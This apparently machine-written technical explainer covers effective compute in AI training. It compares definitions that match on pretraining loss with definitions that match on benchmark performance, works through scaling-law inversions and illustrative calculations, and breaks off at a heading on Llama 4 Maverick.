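# Effective compute defined by training loss and by task performance

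## Training compute, loss and what effective compute is meant to measure

Effective compute measures how good an AI model is by the amount of training compute an older or standard method would have needed to produce an equally good one. For example, if a developer trains a model with better data and a better design, and the old method would have needed five times as much compute to match it, the model's effective compute is five times what the developer used.

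Effective compute helps separate two sources of progress: developers use more computation for each model, and they learn to use it more efficiently. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares the adjustment for efficiency to correcting dollars for inflation, since the same amount of computation achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. The term also appears in economic models of AI progress and in some AI companies' safety policies. But "as good as" can mean at least two things, including that two models predict text equally well or that they score equally on tests. These two definitions can give the same model very different values of effective compute.

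### Training compute

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the parameters step by step so that the model predicts text better, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. For the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a simple estimate is

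C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the six comes from. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which costs 2N operations per token. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, usually a small share of the total. It also assumes that every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, N has to be the number of parameters one token uses.

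The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI give 7.5 × 10²² FLOP as the training compute for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The formula 6ND gives the same figure. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used several thousand times as much compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

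Two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in quality, and effective compute is meant to reflect that difference. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

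### Loss and scaling laws

Most of a language model's training compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss at that position is −ln p, measured in nats (or bits, if the logarithm is base 2). A probability of one half, for example, gives a loss of 0.69 nats. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over many tokens, and lower is better.

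Instead of loss, researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Both numbers depend on the text and its tokenization, so comparing models requires using the same text and adjusting for any difference in tokenization.

Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and the formulas that describe this are scaling laws. A common form is

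L(C) = E + a / C^α

where a and α are fitted constants and E is a floor, the part of the text that no model could predict. Kaplan and colleagues found regular power laws of this kind, without the floor, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models and fitted loss to size and data separately:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Minimising the sum for a fixed C = 6ND gives the best split of a compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. The newer fit implied that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion, or around 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio is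 optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget.

With the constants of that fit, the best attainable loss is roughly 1.69 + (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / C)^(1/6.5). At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, this is 1.93 nats, and ten times the compute lowers it only to 1.86. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes such modest returns to the small exponent and warns that a scaling law is a local empirical model whose slope changes from one setting to another. Converting loss into compute means inverting the formula, so a difference of a few hundredths of a nat becomes a large multiple of compute.

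### Benchmarks and post-training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what people want from a model, but gains in them are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a far greater achievement than going from 89% to 94%, though the gain in points is the same. There is also no obvious way to compare a ten-point gain on a mathematics test with a ten-point gain on a test of knowledge, but converting both gains into compute offers one.

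Benchmark scores also depend on what happens after pretraining. Post-training includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of good answers to requests, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such techniques and others that need no training, such as better prompts. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, but most of the surveyed techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Reasoning training has since become a much larger part of how leading models are made.

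### The definition

Call everything about training except the amount of compute the recipe: architecture, data, optimiser and post-training. A reference family is a set of models of different sizes that all come from one recipe. Choose some measure of performance P, and the family traces out a curve from compute to performance,

P = g(C).

Now take a model M from some other recipe, with actual training compute C_M and performance P(M). Its effective compute is the point on the reference curve where the performance is the same:

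C_eff(M) = g⁻¹(P(M)).

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio C_eff(M) / C_M. A gain of 5 means the reference recipe would have needed five times the compute that M used. Davidson and colleagues calculate it the same way, but compare a model with and without one added technique. They note that the result is relative to a model family.

Let P be loss, and let the reference family consist of models with the best split between size and data. For Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a loss of about 1.99 nats. The reference family reaches that loss at about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while 6ND for Gopher is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher's compute-equivalent gain against this family is therefore about a quarter, meaning that its developers could have reached the same loss with a quarter of the compute.

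The inverse g⁻¹ exists only if performance keeps improving with compute. If the reference family's performance levels off below M's, no amount of reference compute matches M, and the effective compute is undefined. More often, the reference curve ends before reaching M's performance because nobody has trained a large enough reference model, so the effective compute has to be estimated by extrapolation.

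A popular shortcut, set out in an Epoch AI newsletter, calculates effective compute by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain. Using one fixed gain for any amount of compute works only if the gain is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states this condition as an assumption that algorithmic progress is "scale-free". That assumption can fail. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, and found that LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, and a single multiplier as that function's value at one chosen scale.

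The definition does not specify the reference family or the measure. The same experiments show how much the choice of family matters. For the same series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, the compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, by extrapolation from small models, while the gain over ordinary dense transformers stays at about 2.

Even when the model family is fixed, effective compute depends on how performance is measured. In their survey, Davidson and colleagues estimate the compute-equivalent gain for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on examples of instructions being followed and then on human preferences. They put the gain above 3,900 at following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many more. These are rough figures based on other people's results, and Davidson and colleagues have no great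 confidence in any single one, but noise alone can't easily explain so wide a spread. More pretraining is a poor way to teach a model to follow instructions, so matching InstructGPT on that measure through pretraining alone would take an enormous amount of compute.

### Where the idea came from

The term goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, who focused more on images than text. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time, a measure called top-5 accuracy. Hernandez and Brown counted the training operations that later image classifiers, mostly from open-source code, needed to match that score. By 2019 the number had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. The best model, EfficientNet-b0,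 needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half the operations per pass.

The factor of 44 is somewhat sensitive to when AlexNet's training stopped. Training ran for 90 passes over the data, but the model had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30.

Hernandez and Brown estimated effective compute by asking how much compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 models to 2018 capabilities, with more parameters, more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency on the AlexNet test 25-fold. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, an estimate they described as more speculative than the rest of the paper. One reason for caution is that they had measured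 how much less compute a new method needs to reach an old result, whereas effective compute depends on how much more an old method needs to reach a new result. These two factors are equal only if the efficiency gain does not depend on scale. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the second factor could be far larger for new capabilities.

They also found that the rate depended on the task. For translation between English and French, the compute needed to match an earlier system fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months. For the board game Go, it fell eightfold in about a year. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the periods are short and the Go result came from a single research group, but they give no sign of a common figure for all of AI.

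Later papers kept the term but measured performance differently. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) also used ImageNet, but fitted a statistical scaling model. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used perplexity on text, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a capability score estimated from benchmark results.

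Reinforcement learning has a parallel measure. There, an agent learns by trial and error, and there is no next-token loss to plot. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton and colleagues replaced the agent's score with its "intrinsic performance", the least training compute needed to reach the same score, because raw scores rose too unevenly with compute to fit a simple law. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a law that measures performance in compute cannot predict what score an agent will reach with more training compute.

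### One model, three figures

A model's effective compute can depend on the measure used to estimate it. Suppose a developer trains a model M with 10²⁴ FLOP and compares it with a well-measured reference family. On pretraining loss, M matches the reference model trained with ten times M's compute. On a reasoning test, it matches one trained with three times M's compute, and on a factual recall test, one trained with thirty times M's compute.

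| Measure | Effective compute of M | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 |
| Reasoning test | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 |
| Recall test | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30 |

Each line applies the definition correctly. Averaging the two task figures would not remove the disagreement. The geometric mean of 3 and 30 is about 9.5, close to the figure from loss, but the reference model with ten times the compute would still beat M at reasoning and lose to it at recall. If a single underlying quantity determined the loss and both scores, the three figures would agree apart from measurement error. If they still disagree after accounting for that error, no single amount of reference compute is equivalent to M, and a statement of M's effective compute is incomplete unless it names the measure used.

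## Matching on pretraining loss

A model's loss-matched effective compute is the training compute the reference family would need to reach the same loss on a fixed body of text. To calculate it, researchers train reference models with several different amounts of compute, fit a curve relating loss to compute, and use the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's loss.

The curve needs a single loss at each budget, but a developer can spend the same budget on a small model and a lot of text or on a larger model and less text. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps only the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, whatever its size, number of tokens or training settings. If these runs are poorly tuned, the reference curve is too high, and every model looks better against it than it should. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) therefore worked out a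 separate compute-optimal recipe for each architecture they compared in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*.

### Inverting the loss curve

Start from the scaling law L(C) = E + a / C^α, where E is the floor. Subtracting E leaves the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove:

L − E = a / C^α

Solving for C gives the effective compute of a model with loss L:

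C_eff = (a / (L − E))^(1/α)

Dividing by the compute the model actually used gives its compute-equivalent gain. If a reference model with the same training compute has loss L_ref, the gain is

gain = ((L_ref − E) / (L − E))^(1/α)

In words, it is the ratio of the two reducible losses, raised to the power 1/α.

For an invented example, suppose the reference family follows

L = 1.7 + 0.6 × (C / 10²²)^(−0.15)

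A reference model trained with 10²² FLOP then has a loss of 2.3 nats. A model trained with another recipe and the same compute reaches 2.125. The reducible losses are 0.6 and 0.425, and their ratio is 1.41. Raising that ratio to the power 1/0.15, or 6.67, gives an effective compute gain of about 10 times. If the new model reaches 2.100 instead, the ratio is 1.5 and the gain is about 15 times. A further reduction of 0.025 nats, roughly 1% of the loss, therefore increases effective compute by about half.

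The factors are this large mainly because α is small. With α = 0.15, cutting the reducible loss by 1% is equivalent to using about 7% more compute. The floor adds to the effect because the same drop in loss is a larger share of the reducible loss when less of it remains. For a small improvement ΔL, effective compute rises by a fraction of about ΔL / (α(L − E)). On the invented curve, an improvement of 0.01 nats is equivalent to 17% more compute at a loss of 2.125, but to twice the compute at a loss of 1.8. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) converts losses into compute because raw differences in loss are hard to interpret, since going from a loss of 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than going from 3 to 2.

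The conversion also magnifies errors, but random variation between training runs is small enough to be manageable. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tested a change to how transformers represent token positions, and trained each 217-million-parameter model with three random seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was roughly 0.001 to 0.002 nats. At a loss of 2.125 on the invented curve, that would be an error of a few percent in effective compute.

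### The assumed floor

A much larger error can come from the floor E, which nobody can observe directly. Gundlach and colleagues list published fits for broadly similar collections of text, with floors ranging from 1.68 to 2.01 nats. Suppose a researcher has reference runs from the invented family between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, with losses of 2.897 and 2.300 at the two ends. The researcher fits a curve through these two points but assumes a floor different from the true one.

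| Assumed floor | Curve's loss at 10²¹ FLOP | Gain of a model with loss 2.125 | Gain of a model with loss 2.100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.56 | 7.7 | 11 |
| 1.7 (correct) | 2.55 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.9 | 2.53 | 18 | 33 |

The curves with floors of 1.5 and 1.9 differ by less than 0.03 nats at the midpoint, so slightly imperfect tuning of a few reference runs could hide which one is right. Yet their estimates for the new model differ by a factor of two or three, because its loss is lower than any reference run's and the curves diverge outside the measured range. The floor matters far less inside that range. If a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP reaches a loss of 2.4, all four curves give a gain between 3.2 and 4.3.

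Karypis and colleagues had only five model sizes, too few to estimate a floor with any confidence, so they joined neighbouring points with straight lines on a logarithmic compute scale. This slightly overestimates gains when the points are far apart. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, fitted a power law without a floor, so that every positive loss corresponds to a finite amount of compute, whereas a curve with a floor gives no compute value for losses at or below E. But a curve that falls towards zero makes further improvement appear to need less compute than it does, and so understates the gain, as the top row of the table shows.

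Gundlach and colleagues used a floor of 1.9 for every architecture because they considered it a property of the text, not the model. Their overall results changed relatively little when they tried values from 1.6 to 2.2. This is reassuring for their comparison, which used losses of 4.4 and above and the same floor in both curves, but it doesn't carry over to a leading model with a loss close to the floor.

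### Text, tokeniser and context length

The new model and the reference family have to predict the same text, because each test text has its own loss curve and floor.

If the models use different tokenisers, their losses per token need a correction, because a tokeniser that produces longer tokens leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, while another splits the same passage into 200 tokens and has a loss of 2.4. The second model predicted the passage better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 480 nats, against 500 for the first.

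Bits per byte removes this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokeniser:

bits per byte = (loss per token in nats × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The two models score 0.72 and 0.69. The inversion works as before if the researcher also converts the reference losses, because changing the unit multiplies L, E and a by the same number, which cancels in a / (L − E).

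Context length is the amount of preceding text the model can use for each prediction. More context usually makes the next token easier to predict, so a model tested with long passages gets a lower loss than the same model tested with short ones. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts might have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress.

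Smaller details of the test can also matter. Ho and colleagues report that one way of cleaning up WikiText, a standard test text made from Wikipedia articles, improved perplexity by about 10%. That is only 0.105 nats, but in the invented example it would raise a gain of 10 to more than 60. Random variation between training runs has a much smaller effect.

### Estimating gains from published models

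Researchers who want to compare models from different years usually can't retrain them all, so Ho and colleagues gathered published results for models from 2012 to 2023 and added some tests of their own. For 231 models, they had perplexity on WikiText or Penn Treebank (an older test text), publication date, number of parameters and size of the training set.

They then fitted a version of the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues in which the publication year Y makes a model count as larger, and its training data as more plentiful, than they really were:

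N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Here Y₀ is a base year, and n and d are the rates at which methods improve. Effective compute is proportional to N_eff × D_eff. This method uses the typical recipe of the base year, reconstructed by a statistical fit, instead of a trained reference family.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their chosen version accounted for about 91% of the variation in those results. It has no floor because the data were too noisy to estimate one. With a floor, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.8 months, little different from 8.4 months without one.

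The method covers a decade of research that would be too expensive to repeat, but it has weaknesses. It can't separate better data from better algorithms. Later models also used more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of their lower loss came from progress over time rather than from compute. The formula also assumes that progress multiplies effective parameters and data by the same factor at every scale. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues note that no comparison in their data directly shows a gain that large.

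They also applied the inversion to a single innovation, the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling advice to Hoffmann and colleagues', which is often called Chinchilla scaling. For each compute budget, they found the lowest loss possible under the older scaling law, then calculated how much compute would reach the same loss under the newer one. The gain was a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 4 at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

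Gundlach and colleagues get larger gains from a different calculation. They assume the newer loss formula is correct and change only how the developer splits the budget between model size and data. Their result implies almost no gain near 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 3× at 10²² and about 7× at 10²³. The gain grows because the older advice is close to the best split around 10¹⁹ FLOP and gets steadily worse as budgets increase.

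### Gains that change with scale

A gain can also depend on scale because two recipes have different exponents. Suppose the reference family and the new recipe share a floor and have exponents α_ref and α_new. Setting their losses equal gives

gain(C) = k × C^(α_new/α_ref − 1)

where C is the compute of the new model and k is a constant. If the exponents are the same, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing.

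Different exponents explain why the transformer's gain over LSTMs grew with scale in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of broadly similar size, on the same web text with the same tokeniser. For each architecture, they separately tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. By the formula above, the transformer's gain rises about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in its compute.

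Their gains are 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which the transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 at a loss of 4.4, which it reaches with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26, so the growth in the gain is more certain than the exact values. These runs used passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers probably benefit more than LSTMs from long contexts, so the transformer's advantage might be larger with longer passages.

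Most improvements don't behave like this. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four later refinements of the transformer, the exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089, so those refinements are worth roughly a constant factor over the range of their experiments.

Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain over earlier architectures at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This isn't directly comparable with 7.9 because it is for a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten billion times larger. Their estimate is nearly the same at 10²² FLOP, at 6.6. Their method could hardly have shown a gain that grows with scale, because their formula represents the transformer as multiplying the loss by a constant and leaves the exponents unchanged.

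A gain measured on small models is therefore a poor guide to the gain on large ones unless researchers know how it changes with scale. They can extrapolate, but the result is sensitive to the fitted exponents. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and, including other innovations, estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

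Newer work finds that some gains grow with scale while others shrink. Chen and colleagues tested transformers that gain layers during training. An ordinary transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹. To check the fit, they trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest compute in the fitted data, and its loss matched the prediction. Their projection of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP is less certain because it extends several thousand times beyond that model's compute. By contrast, the gain that Karypis and colleagues measured shrank from about 7% for their smallest model to 3.4% at 2.5 billion parameters.

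Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few scale-dependent changes could account for much of the measured efficiency gain. If so, developers of small models have gained much less from the past decade of research than developers of large ones.

### The case for loss

Despite these difficulties, researchers who work on pretraining usually choose loss, partly because it varies smoothly. The test set of Gundlach and colleagues has 500,000 tokens, and each contributes a graded measurement, while a benchmark may have a few hundred questions that a model gets right or wrong. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) plots both loss and benchmark scores for the same experiments. The trends are roughly the same, but the benchmark plots are much noisier, probably because the benchmarks have so few questions.

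Loss is also easy to measure. The model only has to process a text once, and nobody has to write questions or grade answers. Loss can be measured at every scale, including for models with a few million parameters that could not answer exam questions, so researchers can fit a curve before they pay for a large run. The final experiments of Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100s, processors that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

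Benchmark scores also stop separating the new model from the reference family once both score close to 100%, whereas loss can keep falling as long as it is above the floor. Because pretraining minimises loss, a better architecture or optimiser affects it directly, and the measurement doesn't depend on how someone prompts the model or scores its answers. Loss is also useful for studying past progress, because papers have reported perplexity for many years and perplexity converts directly into the loss that scaling laws describe. Ho and colleagues give this as a reason for using loss.

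I think these reasons are strong for comparing the efficiency of pretraining methods, but weaker for judging how capable a finished model is.

### Which text, and which models

Loss-matched effective compute depends on the text the model has to predict. Roland and colleagues show this in experiments on removing chosen subjects from a model's knowledge. They record a standard model's loss about 100 times during its training, fit a curve to those losses and invert it. This gives a compute ratio, the fraction of the standard model's training after which it had the same loss as the modified model. They fit a separate curve for each subject.

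In one experiment, small models were trained on children's stories with some topics left out. A model that had seen stories about alien encounters but none about deadlines had a compute ratio of 0.99 on the first topic and 0.65 on the second. An average over all the stories would hide most of that difference. A single training run can substitute for a reference family and takes less compute, but a half-finished run usually has a higher loss than a model whose training was planned to stop at that point.

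The gap between texts can grow with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses the same kind of inversion and finds a smaller exponent on the subject the filter removes. As filtered models get larger, an unfiltered model would need a smaller fraction of their compute to match them on that subject.

Ordinary choices of training data have similar effects. Ho and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59, a drop of 0.39 nats in loss, when its developers included Wikipedia and other high-quality text in a training set of fixed size. Part of the drop may reflect a generally better model, but part must come from training on text that resembles the test. The same change could produce a much smaller gain, or none, on a different kind of test text.

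Loss is also a poor measure of models after post-training. Post-training shifts a model's probabilities towards useful answers and away from the many ways a web page might continue, so the model's loss on ordinary text can rise while the model gets better at the tasks people give it. If post-training raised the loss in the invented example from 2.125 to 2.175, the model's loss-matched gain would fall from 10 to below 5, however much its answers improved.

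Researchers can avoid this by measuring the model before post-training, but the result then leaves out whatever post-training adds. Ho and colleagues state that their estimates cover only pretraining and exclude better fine-tuning and prompting. Outsiders often can't make the measurement, because many companies don't release the model from before post-training or show the probabilities it assigns to a given text.

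## Matching on task performance

A model's task-matched effective compute is the training compute the reference family would need to get the same benchmark score. Researchers find it by giving the reference models the same tasks, plotting their scores against training compute, and reading off the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. Scoring a benchmark requires only a model's answers, so outsiders can test a model even when its developer doesn't share the probabilities it assigns to its outputs.

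Researchers use the term compute-equivalent gain for both kinds of matching. Davidson and colleagues apply it mainly to benchmark scores, while Epoch AI has also used it for experiments that compared small models at equal loss on web text.

### One benchmark, an average or an index

The score can come from a single benchmark, from the average of several, or from a capability index, which is one number fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks. Each choice gives a different definition of effective compute. Suppose a developer trains a model M with 10²³ FLOP and gives two tests to M and three reference models.

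| Model | Training compute | Test A | Test B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10²³ FLOP | 50% | 5% | 27% |
| Reference | 10²⁴ FLOP | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| Reference | 10²⁵ FLOP | 88% | 95% | 92% |
| M | 10²³ FLOP | 88% | 50% | 69% |

On Test A alone, M matches the reference model trained with 100 times M's compute. On Test B alone, it matches the one trained with 10 times M's compute.

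To match on the average, the developer averages the scores first and then looks up the compute. If the reference scores follow smooth S-shaped curves, the reference family reaches an average of 69% at about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of about 15. A reference model of that size would score about 76% on Test A and 62% on Test B, so it would match M's average but not M's score on either test.

A fitted index instead gives each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and then gives each model the single capability value that best predicts its scores. In this example, a least-squares fit gives M the same value as a reference model with about 11 times M's compute. This is close to the figure from Test B, which has more influence on the fit because its scores change faster with capability.

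Researchers have used both averaged and fitted combined scores. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted, and its values come with error margins. For instance, Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4.

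### Estimating gains from published scores

Ideally, researchers would train models with and without a technique at several sizes, each with the best split between parameters and data. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they looked for suitable pairs of models in other people's papers. They called the techniques they studied enhancements, and their procedure goes roughly like this:

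1. Choose a paper that tests an enhancement, and list the benchmarks that have scores both with and without it.
2. On each benchmark, find a larger model without the enhancement that scores below a smaller model with it. If possible, the two should share an architecture and training method and differ only in size, amount of data and the enhancement.
3. Divide the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's.
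4. If several pairs qualify, keep the highest ratio, unless there is a specific reason to reject a pair.

The ratio is a lower bound:

gain > C_large / C_small

The smaller model did better than the larger one, so if scores rise with compute, the family without the enhancement would need more compute than C_large to match the smaller model's score.

One example is verification, in which a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second, fine-tuned copy picks the one most likely to be correct. A version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters and a verifier outscored the 175-billion-parameter version, which was fine-tuned on the same problems but had no verifier. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much compute, so the gain from verification is more than 26.

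Sometimes no pair qualifies. If the enhanced model falls only slightly short of the larger one, Davidson and colleagues use the ratio as a rough estimate instead of a bound. Otherwise, they fit a curve to the scores of models without the enhancement, if there are enough. They had only two model sizes when they estimated the gain from checking each step of a verifier's training solutions instead of only the final answer. The step-by-step checks added 8 percentage points, while about 200 times as much pretraining compute added 20. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

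They rejected some comparisons that would have inflated the results or made them hard to interpret. When a paper had several baselines, they used the strongest. When a model combined several enhancements and they wanted the effect of only one, they dropped the comparison. They also left out results that another language model had graded, and benchmarks of fairness, alignment or safety, which are less closely related to capability.

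They gave no figure for many agents, which are programs that let a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. A plain language model can't run a chemistry experiment, for example, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that can.

### How much the gains vary

According to Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress, Davidson and colleagues usually found gains of 5 to 30 times from a single enhancement. But the gain from the same enhancement often differs greatly between benchmarks.

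| Enhancement | A larger gain | A smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model that can use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on factual questions | None on translation |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | About 2 on PhysicalQA, a test of everyday physics |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 5 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems |

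The last row compares two mathematics tests, so a difference in subject can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the fitted curve, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of their estimates from such curves implausibly high. But direct comparisons also show a gap. On MATH, an 8-billion-parameter model with the fine-tuning beat a 540-billion-parameter model without it, so the gain was more than 67. On GSM8K, a fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the same 540-billion-parameter model, so the gain was below 9.

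A gain can be large because the enhancement helps a lot or because more pretraining hardly helps on that benchmark. If each tenfold increase in compute adds only one point to the reference family's score, an enhancement that adds three points has a gain of 1,000.

The choice of reference family also matters. For chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, Davidson and colleagues found gains of about 9x on several benchmarks with Google's PaLM models. This was an overestimate, because the largest PaLM model had too little training data for its size, so extra compute improved its scores less than it should have. A second estimate, with newer models and mostly less mathematical tests, found gains of only 1.2x to 2x on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, which made that benchmark's estimate meaningless.

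The range of 5 to 30 is also subject to a selection effect, because researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well and are more likely to compare it with a larger model when the comparison favors it. The range therefore describes the gains from single enhancements on benchmarks that suited them, not the gain in general ability.

### Comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3

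Matching on task performance is simplest when two models used the same training compute. Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. It estimates that the two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU.

By a rough calculation, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors to train the larger gpt-oss-120b, and a little over a tenth as many for gpt-oss-20b. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the processors ran at 40% of that speed, 210,000 hours come to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues give 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

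To convert the difference in scores into compute, Epoch AI used the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. This gave an efficiency improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. Over about five years, the total gain is 30 to 3,000 times, so the comparison is good evidence that the gain was large but leaves its size very uncertain.

The reference models are one source of uncertainty. OpenAI's later GPT models had better recipes as well as more compute, so their scores probably rise faster with compute than they would have with GPT-3's recipe, which makes the gain look too small. But the result might not carry over to other tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that the gpt-oss models were good at the kinds of reasoning OpenAI had targeted but had very little knowledge of the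 world.

There are few other benchmarks to check. Epoch AI points out that before GPT-5 came out, models already scored close to the maximum on most benchmarks where GPT-3 had a meaningful score, with OpenAI's o3 at 93% on MMLU. GPT-3 would fail nearly every question on newer benchmarks.

### Meta's comparison with Llama 4 Maverick

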